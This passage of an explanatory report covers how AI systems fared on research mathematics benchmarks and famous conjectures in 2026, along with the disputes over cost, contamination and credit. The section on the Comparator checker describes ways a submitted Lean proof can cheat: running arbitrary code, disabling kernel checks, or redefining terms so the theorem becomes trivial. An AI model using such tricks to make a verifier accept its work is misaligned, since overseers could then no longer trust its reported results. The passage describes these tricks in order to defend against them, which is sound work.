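A model's solution can overlap with the literature to different degrees. At one extreme, the model has read the proof. Towards the other, it combines published techniques in a way nobody had tried, which Adamczewski and Bloom count as legitimate research. They also add to Tao's list of gaps that different models are rarely tested on the same problems under the same conditions, so nobody can tell when an ability first appeared, let alone which change in training produced it.

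### First Proof in February

Tao singled out First Proof as an independent assessment. The research mathematicians who run it began in February 2026 with ten questions from their own work. They had proved each answer in at most five pages but had never put the proofs online. According to *First Proof* (2026), they posted the answers in encrypted form and released them after a week.

This rules out copying the exact solution and guarantees that each question has a fairly short answer. The February round had few other controls. Anyone could take part, nobody verified that the AI systems had worked alone, and participants judged the proofs in an informal online discussion.

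OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. OpenAI initially thought the proof for Problem 2 was likely correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it said that this proof was wrong and that at least five others had a high chance of being correct. Its staff had sometimes told the model to retry strategies that looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a controlled evaluation.

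The model was still in training during that week, which bears directly on difficulty transfer. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that it could already solve Problems 9 and 10 when he first tried it, and that it solved at least three more as training continued. This comes close to a before-and-after test, since the problems stayed the same while the model changed. But the later versions also benefited from more attempts and from people who had seen what earlier versions tried. OpenAI said the training aimed at greater rigour but did not say what problems it used.

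### Thirty referees in June

In the next round, the First Proof team ran every test itself. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Before the team chose the problems, the people who wrote them tried them on several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 30 minutes per query. None of the models solved any of the problems.

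Four systems then each received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no human input. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt per problem. The other three were scaffolds from academic teams. ProofCouncil came from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus that included Liam Price, who had prompted the solution of Problem #1196. The other two came from Princeton and from UCLA, where Tao was one of the principal investigators.

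The systems produced 39 solutions. The organisers gave them animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and two or three of the 30 referees read each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if a referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Jiang and colleagues caution that this combined figure for all four systems is not any one system's score. ProofCouncil did best, with passing solutions to seven problems by First Proof's later count, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had five. First Proof receives donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it publishes the solutions, referee reports and logs, so outsiders can examine its verdicts.

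The referees did not always agree, so a single pass or fail is less certain than the totals suggest. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which used the June solutions to test automatic graders, dropped one error-prone system and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, leaving 16 of about 30.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems recorded beforehand how hard each one was, but their estimates did not always match how the systems performed. Larry Guth estimated that his proof for Problem 4 took him about two weeks, at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Problem 5 took a group of three specialists four to five weeks, but one system solved it by a different route that impressed the referees.

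Problem 2 shows how much easier a problem can be for someone who knows the literature. It is a variant of an old question about how short a paper strip can be and still form a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz solved the original question after about four years of on-and-off work and published the proof. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with triangles that stretch and shrink, so that nobody could simply cite his theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to solve the variant fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know it might need years.

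Three systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. Some passages followed his paper line by line, down to its labels, without crediting it. The years Schwartz spent on the problem suggest it was very hard, but a system that had absorbed his paper only had to adapt the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results. The systems' proofs often covered routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones.

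### The October round

First Proof tested five systems in October on ten more problems, now with proofs of up to twelve pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could cost more than no answer, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results:

- ProofCouncil: 9 correct
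- GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI: 7
- MerLean, an academic scaffold: 4
- Siege, Anthropic's scaffold for Claude Opus 5.5: 3, with five problems left unanswered
- Humanize, a scaffold for the open-weight model Kimi K3: 0

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that ProofCouncil and MerLean both relied partly on GPT-6 Astra. Systems built on this model solved nine, seven or four problems, depending on the scaffold (the program around the model). The difference between nine and seven could easily be chance, but the difference between nine and four is less likely to be. Someone who saw only ProofCouncil's score might credit the model with ability that came from the scaffold, while someone who saw only MerLean's would underrate the model.

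Humanize's score of zero is the most interesting result for difficulty transfer because its model, Kimi K3, had scored 35 and 42 points in two private tests on the 2026 Olympiad, both enough for gold. Every proof that Humanize submitted contained major errors. This suggests that Olympiad ability does not carry over to research problems by itself, but the scaffold may have hurt the model's performance, and Humanize and Siege ran without the web search that the other three systems had.

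GPT-6 Astra solved two more problems than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had in June, but Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Each problem in the October round was solved by at least one system. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that First Proof's problems may not be hard enough for current systems.

### Sixty-eight open conjectures

Their own test, FrontierMath Erdős, uses 68 conjectures that Bloom chose in August 2026 from the open problems on his website. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. No proof of any of them was known at the time, so a model whose training data ended before then cannot have read one.

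Bloom estimated that AI systems had already solved three to five problems of this calibre, which the list excludes. The list is therefore probably somewhat harder for AI than one drawn up a year earlier would have been.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use Python, a computer algebra system, Lean and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It succeeds by proving either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, so the task is still fair if the conjecture is false.

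Comparator, which Lean's manual recommends for checking untrusted proofs, decides whether a submission counts. Its designers assumed that the submitter might cheat. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles, switch off the kernel's checks, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Comparator therefore compiles the submission in a sealed environment that the model can't reach, checks that the theorem and every definition behind it match the trusted version, and rechecks the proof.

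Whether a Lean statement matches the original problem still depends on people. Volunteers had already written 50 of the 68 statements for a public collection. AI wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved #74 for $218 and proved #126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved nothing.

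### The result that did not count

GPT-6 Astra also disproved #1 in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the program that tracked spending used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. An attempt recorded as reaching the $300 limit had therefore cost about $550, and the disproof of #1 had cost $405.

Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and counted only solutions under $300. The correction is imperfect because the model could see the wrong figures while it worked. When it had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 still available, and it might have worked differently if it had seen the correct figures.

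Problem #1, which dates from 1931, asks how small the largest number in a set of a given size can be if all the set's subsets must have different sums. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on the powers of two by more than some fixed factor. The best earlier construction improved on them by a factor of about 2.3. GPT-6 Astra proved that large enough sets can improve on them by any factor, but its proof doesn't show how large the sets must be.

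### How the disproof of #74 works

Two colours are enough to make linked points in a network always differ, unless the network contains a loop with an odd number of points. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi considered infinite networks that are nearly free of odd loops, meaning that deleting at most f(n) links from any part with n points removes every odd loop in that part. They suspected that some such network would still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grew.

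GPT-6 Astra proved that if f(n) grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If three colours are enough for every finite part of an infinite network, they are enough for the whole. The proof can therefore deal with finite networks only.
2. Delete a few links to destroy the shortest odd loops, then a few more to destroy slightly longer ones, and continue until no odd loops remain. Two colours, say red and blue, now suffice.
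3. Put the links back in reverse order, one batch at a time. A restored link may join two points of the same colour, and the third colour repairs the clash. Take a loop of five points. With one link deleted, it is a chain coloured red, blue, red, blue, red. Restoring the link joins the two red ends, and changing one of them to green fixes the colouring.
4. In a large network, such repairs could put two green points next to each other. Because each batch contains few links, the argument can control where green appears, and it keeps that control until every link is back.

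Bloom describes this proof as elementary. The difficulty lay in finding an argument that goes against what the three mathematicians had expected.

### Repeated attempts and the cost of a solution

Epoch AI later made more attempts with the same model, with larger budgets and various set-ups. GPT-6 Astra solved three more conjectures, for a total of five. These are the results for every conjecture that it solved at least once:

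| Conjecture | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures and solved none of them.

Luck had little to do with the model's six successes in six attempts on #74, because a model that succeeded 60% of the time would do that in fewer than one case in 20. By the model's success rate, #74 was easy, although it had been open since at least 1982. By Adamczewski and Bloom's first count, the six disproofs used three distinct arguments, so the model was not simply repeating one solution.

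One success in three attempts is much weaker evidence, since it is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 5% to 80%. Problem #548, a conjecture from 1962, states that a network with enough links must contain every tree-shaped network of a given size. GPT-6 Astra's proof, which counts the orderings of the network's points in two ways, is surprisingly short, but the model failed to find it in two of three attempts, which suggests that even a short proof can be hard to find.

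The cost of a successful attempt understates the cost of finding a solution, which includes the failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra's two counted solutions cost less than $250 each, but 68 attempts at $300 come to about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. The five solutions in the larger set cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each. The extra attempts found more results, but at a much higher cost per solution, because most of the money was spent on conjectures the model never solved.

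First Proof (2026) gives total costs for two of its systems, which allows the same calculation with failures included:

| Test | System | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | about $23 |
| First Proof, June | ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | about $455 |
| First Proof, October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | about $5 |
| First Proof, October | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | about $210 |
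| FrontierMath Erdős, scored run | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | about $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 5 of 68 | over $44,000 |

The gap between $5 and $10,000 exaggerates how much harder the Erdős conjectures are. GPT-6 Astra could write its First Proof answers in ordinary prose and cite known theorems, but for an Erdős conjecture it had to write out every step in Lean, including any standard result missing from Lean's library. It may have found correct arguments that it could not formalise within its budget.

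### What the tests leave open

People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, according to the website for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Epoch AI had solved five of them with GPT-6 Astra by September. In October, OpenAI released new proofs that solved many at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results in that release on 372 of about 4,000 problems tried. GPT-6 Astra's benchmark score remains 3%, because OpenAI used an internal model and did not work under the benchmark's limits.

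These solutions will eventually enter training data, so the benchmark excludes any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and compares models on the rest. The list of usable problems shrinks as systems improve, and the remaining conjectures are likely to be the hardest for AI.

Neither project can show how hard the training problems were, and OpenAI has not disclosed the ones used for GPT-6 Astra. If they included research-level problems, an Erdős conjecture might be only slightly harder than what the model was trained on.

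Both tests also give the model a finished statement to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what the crucial lemmas should say is often much harder than proving them.

A proof of a famous conjecture may contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that specialists had worked on for decades, so that slight variations on known methods would be less likely to succeed, but they accept that some may have simple solutions that everyone missed. The proofs of #126 use elementary methods and are reasonably short. Bloom considers the proof of #571 the most difficult of the five. That problem concerns how many links a network can have before it must contain a given pattern, and mathematicians have not yet worked out how the proof relates to the substantial earlier research on the question.

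## Two famous conjectures refuted in 2026: unit distances and the Jacobian

An internal OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture, Problem #90, in May 2026, so Adamczewski and Bloom could not use it in FrontierMath Erdős. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Both conjectures were at least 80 years old.

### How often the same distance can occur

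The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. In a large square grid, almost every point has four neighbours at distance 1, and each pair involves two points, so the total is about 2n.

In 1946 Erdős did better with a finer grid. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, a step of five places along a row has length 1, and so does a step of three places across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point in the middle then has 12 neighbours at distance 1, and the total number of unit distances is about 6n. With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. Larger grids allow spacings of 1/√m for numbers m that are sums of two squares in more ways. The total grows like n^(1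 + c/log log n) for some constant c, and the exponent falls slowly towards 1 because log log n grows without limit.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In 1982 he offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and he later raised the prize to $500. The best upper bound, which Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3). The conjecture became more believable when other mathematicians showed that the number of unit distances stays close to n for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. To refute it, someone had to find arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0.

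### Points from higher dimensions

Erdős's grid is easier to generalise if we treat its points as complex numbers. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies at distance 1 from zero. Adding this number to a point of the grid with spacing 1/5 gives another grid point one unit away. Using more primes that factor this way gives more such steps but requires a finer grid.

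The model replaced the complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers, with the integers of larger number fields, number systems that also contain roots of more complicated polynomials. In the fields it used, each number has f different images in the plane. Listing all f images places the number in a space of 2f dimensions, where the field's integers form a regular lattice. The construction takes the points of a slightly finer lattice that lie within a bounded region and keeps only the first image of each. This gives a set of points in the plane, and no two lattice points share the same first image.

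Suppose the lattice contains many numbers whose images all lie at distance 1 from zero. Adding one of them to a lattice point moves each of the point's images by one unit. If the region is large enough, enough of the shifted points stay inside it that the average number of unit neighbours per point grows at least as fast as A^f for some A greater than 1. The number of points, n, grows no faster than B^f. Each point therefore has at least n^δ unit neighbours on average, where δ = log A / log B, and the total number of unit distances grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ).

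To get that many numbers, the proof fixes t primes that factor completely in the field. Each gives f pairs of factors, as 5 gave one pair, and choosing one factor from every pair gives 2^(tf) combinations. These factors are ideals, which replace ordinary numbers where unique factorisation fails, and they are grouped into classes. Any two combinations in the same class yield a number of the required kind. If there are at most H^f classes, some class contains at least (2^t/H)^f combinations. The proof therefore needs fields in which f grows without limit while H and the t primes stay fixed, with 2^t larger than H.

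Number theorists already knew how to build such fields. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives infinite towers of fields with H under control, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make chosen primes factor completely in every field of the tower. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace the argument about classes to earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and identify the unbounded degree of the field as a novel ingredient. As n grows, Erdős's construction uses more primes in a fixed field, whereas the model's construction keeps the primes fixed and changes the field.

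Will Sawin, one of the paper's nine authors, explains why people were unlikely to make this change. The natural first experiment is to repeat Erdős's argument in one larger field, but every choice of field gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so the result doesn't suggest trying a sequence of fields.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May. It described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, scaffolded to search through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but did not say how many problems the collection held, how many the model failed on, or how hard the model's training problems were.

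OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* includes the full prompt, which an AI system wrote. The prompt defines the problem and requires a proof that Erdős's bound either holds or fails, without indicating which to expect. It states that partial progress does not count. An automated grader judged the answer very likely correct before any person looked at it closely. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof.

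OpenAI published the model's final answer word for word, about two pages of dense mathematics. The chain of thought behind it ran to hundreds of pages, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, and OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of it. After the proof was verified, OpenAI also charted how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. But OpenAI already knew its model could solve this problem, so the chart can't replace the missing count of failures on the other problems.

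Some evidence suggests that the new model's training was not essential. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many agents work on a problem and pass partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. It reports that the system, running without internet access on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model in use before OpenAI's announcement, reached the same central idea after 15 rounds. Outside experts had not checked the resulting 22-page draft, and the developers chose the problem after they knew that a disproof existed.

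### Checking and improving the proof

OpenAI sent a draft to outside mathematicians, including several number theorists. Nine of them confirmed the argument and wrote a shorter version. The model had used many primes and a tower built from cubic fields. Sawin saw that a single prime is enough, and Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. Their worked example uses the prime 101.

The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, so n, the number of points, would need about 5 × 10^36 digits for the extra factor to reach 2. Sawin then tightened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014, for which 22 digits are enough, ignoring constants. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a running record of the known bounds, puts the limit of this method at about 1.243, below the upper bound of 4/3. Bloom, Sawin and two other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of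 another Erdős conjecture for real numbers, which said that a set's sums and products cannot both grow slowly.

A Lean proof followed, and its length shows how much the argument relies on earlier theory. Epoch AI reports that the written proof is 18 pages long, while the Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

### Local and global inverses

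The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps. Such a map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, with each output a polynomial in the inputs. In two variables, one example is

F(x, y) = (x + (x + y)², y − (x + y)²).

The Jacobian determinant is the determinant of the table of partial derivatives, which record how fast each output changes with each input. With s short for x + y, the first row of the table is 1 + 2s and 2s, and the second is −2s and 1 − 2s. The determinant is (1 + 2s)(1 − 2s) + 4s², which equals 1 everywhere. The outputs u and v add up to x + y, so the map also has a polynomial inverse, given by x = u − (u + v)² and y = v + (u + v)².

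If the determinant is non-zero at a point, the map is one-to-one near that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map is one-to-one on the whole space and has a polynomial inverse. A counterexample therefore needs a constant non-zero determinant and two points with the same image, since no inverse could send that image back to both.

### Three points with one image

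Alpöge posted a counterexample in three variables on X on 19 July 2026, with a message that gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. The three outputs are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Changing the signs of both x and y only changes the signs of the last two outputs, which are zero here, so the third point maps to the same place.

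The determinant takes longer by hand, but a few lines of Python with the free algebra package SymPy will do it:

```
from sympy import *
x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
F = Matrix([(1+x*y)**3*z + y**2*(1+x*y)*(4+3*x*y),
            y + 3*x*(1+x*y)**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(4+3*x*y),
            2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))
```

The program prints −2. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day, and others did so in Lean. They also report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. This credit does not establish how closely people directed the search or how many attempts failed.

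### Why blind search would miss it

Two days after the announcement, Tao explained the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, a small slip.) The three outputs together have only 360 coefficients to adjust. A random search of coefficients would therefore have almost no chance of success, even though checking a candidate takes seconds.

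The example seems less surprising given its origin. The product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one in two letters s and t is a cubic. Most cubics are products of three different linear factors, so they arise in three ways, depending on which factor is the linear polynomial. The map from pairs to products is therefore three-to-one. But it is one-to-one near any pair whose linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, because a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so it stays clear which root belongs to which polynomial.

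Tao imposes a condition that keeps the two polynomials' roots apart and rules out doubling one polynomial while halving the other. Also fixing one coefficient of the cubic leaves a three-dimensional set of pairs. Surprisingly, ordinary coordinates x, y and z describe this set completely, with polynomial formulas in both directions. In these coordinates, the three colliding points are the three ways of factoring s²t − t³/4, which equals t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

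Tao had no fully satisfying geometric reason for the last step. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine* (2026) later gave an explanation that does not depend on a choice of coordinates. It also notes that Andy Jiang had found a geometric account with AI a day after the announcement. By then Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) later constructed examples in which a typical point has as many preimages as one likes. The two-variable case is still open.

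The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture also refuted other conjectures, including Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture, which concerns what happens when a certain differential operator is applied repeatedly to powers of a polynomial. Zhao had shown that his conjecture is equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture in all dimensions. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) uses the new map to construct explicit counterexamples to the Vanishing Conjecture.

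### How new the ideas were

Mathematicians disagree about how original the unit distance proof is. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" but executed like an amazing mathematician. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's. He thinks people missed it because finding it required someone who spent serious time on the problem, tried to disprove the conjecture, believed that other number fields could work, and knew enough class field theory.

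Melanie Matchett Wood goes further. She believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. Jacob Tsimerman's experience counts against this, though only as one case. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree and got nowhere. Letting the degree grow had occurred to him, but he found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out, and he warns against calling a finished proof obvious. (Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining OpenAI.)

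Wood also objects that the model's paper did not properly credit closely related work, and that the announcement leaves out the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For unit distances, he thinks a short list would help a lot: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try fields of increasing degree. He guesses that Guth and Katz's solution of the related distinct distances problem would need a much longer list. Hint length is a better guide to how far a model has gone beyond its training than the 80 years the problem stood open, since mathematicians spent much of that time trying to prove something false. But Gowers admits he is speculating, and nobody has measured hint lengths for these proofs or for any model's training problems.

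### Refuting and proving

Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He reasoned that a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, while a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

That picture fits neither case well. The point sets in the unit distance proof are far too large for a program to build and count, so no scorer could have guided a search towards them, and the model had to prove that they exist. The Jacobian map is small enough to check at once, but Tao's count rules out finding it by trying coefficients blindly. Any searching the models did was through ideas, most of which other people had already published.

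A better reason to expect more refutations is that people had put more effort into finding proofs than counterexamples. Bloom thinks most of the work on unit distances went into proving the bound, and Gowers says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. According to Shankar, most of the model's recorded reasoning went into finding a counterexample. Models may have the greatest advantage where experts share a mistaken belief, in which case their success would depend partly on which conjectures happen to be false.

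Neither refutation produced the kind of theory that a proof might have produced. Bloom points out that the unit distance construction introduces no powerful new geometric tools, although it shows that number theory is more useful in geometry than people suspected.

Models have proved conjectures as well as refuted them. GPT-6 Astra settled five conjectures in Epoch AI's tests, proving three and disproving two, and the solution to #1196 was also a proof. Gowers himself bet in May that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

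## Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis: machine-checked proofs and disputes over them

In September 2026, four months after Gowers made his bet, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. In November Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Both proofs passed Lean's checks, and few mathematicians doubt them. The disputes have been about credit, OpenAI's possible use of unpublished work, and the value of a proof that nobody fully understands.

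### Whether a smooth flow can break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. The main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up everything that pushes on it. A fluid can concentrate its motion into ever smaller and faster whirls, while friction smooths them out. The prize problem asks whether friction always wins in three dimensions. If it doesn't, some smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed near some point grows beyond every limit within a finite time.

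Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the answer has no immediate practical use because real fluids consist of molecules. The Clay Institute accepts an example of a blow-up that includes an outside force, provided the force is smooth. According to Scientific American, most experts left the force out because they assumed it made no difference, but including it led to the solution.

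Luis Martínez-Zoroa began developing this approach in his 2021 doctoral thesis and continued it with Diego Córdoba, his thesis supervisor. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combined them in what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade" to produce a flow that blows up. They did this without computers, whereas most specialists were using computers to simulate a promising flow and then proving that the simulation's errors were too small to matter.

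Each layer of the cascade needs only a smooth force, but an infinite sum of smooth functions can be rough. For example, the waves cos(x), cos(4x)/2, cos(16x)/4 and so on are all smooth, but each is half as high and a quarter as wide as the one before, so its slopes are twice as steep, and the sum of all the waves has no slope at any point. By 2023 the pair could make the Euler equations, which leave out friction, blow up under a rough force, but this result did not meet the Clay Institute's conditions. The remaining problem was to find a cascade whose combined force stays smooth.

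### Ten thousand agents

On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other prominent ones. In the company's account, which Willison quotes, agents running the model reached a Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it in Lean in another 17 hours. About 10,000 agents took part, sending each other 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars. Nearly 100 agents had already found a blow-up in the Euler equations in about 50 hours.

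OpenAI disclosed much more about this search than about those behind its Olympiad or unit distance results. Its account gives a rough count of failures, since six Millennium problems were open and OpenAI announced a solution to one. The full effort used about 300 billion tokens, more than half of them on other problems. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model, though Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company calling it "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

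Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published a strategy that used an outside force and a cascade, so the agents' remaining task was to extend the pair's results to a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story. Specialists had not managed this last step, but it is much smaller than the problem's reputation suggests. The proof also leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

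### Buckmaster's account and OpenAI's

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same approach with Alpöge for about a year. They used several AI models, mainly Anthropic's but also OpenAI's. By Buckmaster's account, progress was slow until 15 August, when they found a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had a Lean-verified proof. They were preparing a readable version when OpenAI heard of their progress. The pair hurriedly released three papers late on 7 September, twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster apologised that one of them "can only be described as AI slop". They also believed they had a blow-up for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but Lean had not finished checking the proof.

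Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the pair's method after learning of their progress. He also asks whether the pair's private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shaped the company's proof, according to *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026). He says that in a call on 6 September, Bubeck proposed that Buckmaster write up the Navier–Stokes result as sole author, leaving out Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's main competitor.

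OpenAI agrees that the rumours prompted its effort and concedes priority to the pair on the three-dimensional Euler equations, but it claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck says that the internal model solved the Euler problem by totally different means, and that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. He denies that OpenAI drew on the pair's work: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models."

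That sentence covers prompts but not training data, and outsiders cannot check either. The similarity of method proves little, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public and any capable model could have started from them. But even an honest rumour helps, because someone who hears that a problem has just been solved knows that a solution is within reach. Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 did better on Erdős problems when they kept it from thinking the problems were unsolved. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't help here, because a verified proof cannot "settle scientific credit or establish that the discovery process was fair", as the mathematician Olga Holtz, quoted by Torres, points out.

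Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun made a similar complaint about an earlier OpenAI result. They had discussed a conjecture of Gromov's with ChatGPT and believe that OpenAI's model absorbed those discussions before refuting the conjecture in August. No public evidence settles either their complaint or Buckmaster's allegation.

### The ten results of August

The refutation was one of ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August, in fields from geometry to quantum information. OpenAI says that an internal model found the arguments, that people wrote them up with the model's help, and that the model then formalised all ten in Lean.

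*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 reports by people who had examined individual chapters. None of the reports contains a confirmed error in a main result that has survived scrutiny. One reviewer reported a wrong probability in the chapter on quantum games and had a counterexample to the formula, but the claim had to be withdrawn. The printed formula was right, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

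The weakest point is the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One reviewer wanted only minor changes, but another found the analysis too compressed to verify independently and asked for a major revision. Neither found an error, and Lean has accepted a formal version of the theorem, so the doubt is about the written argument.

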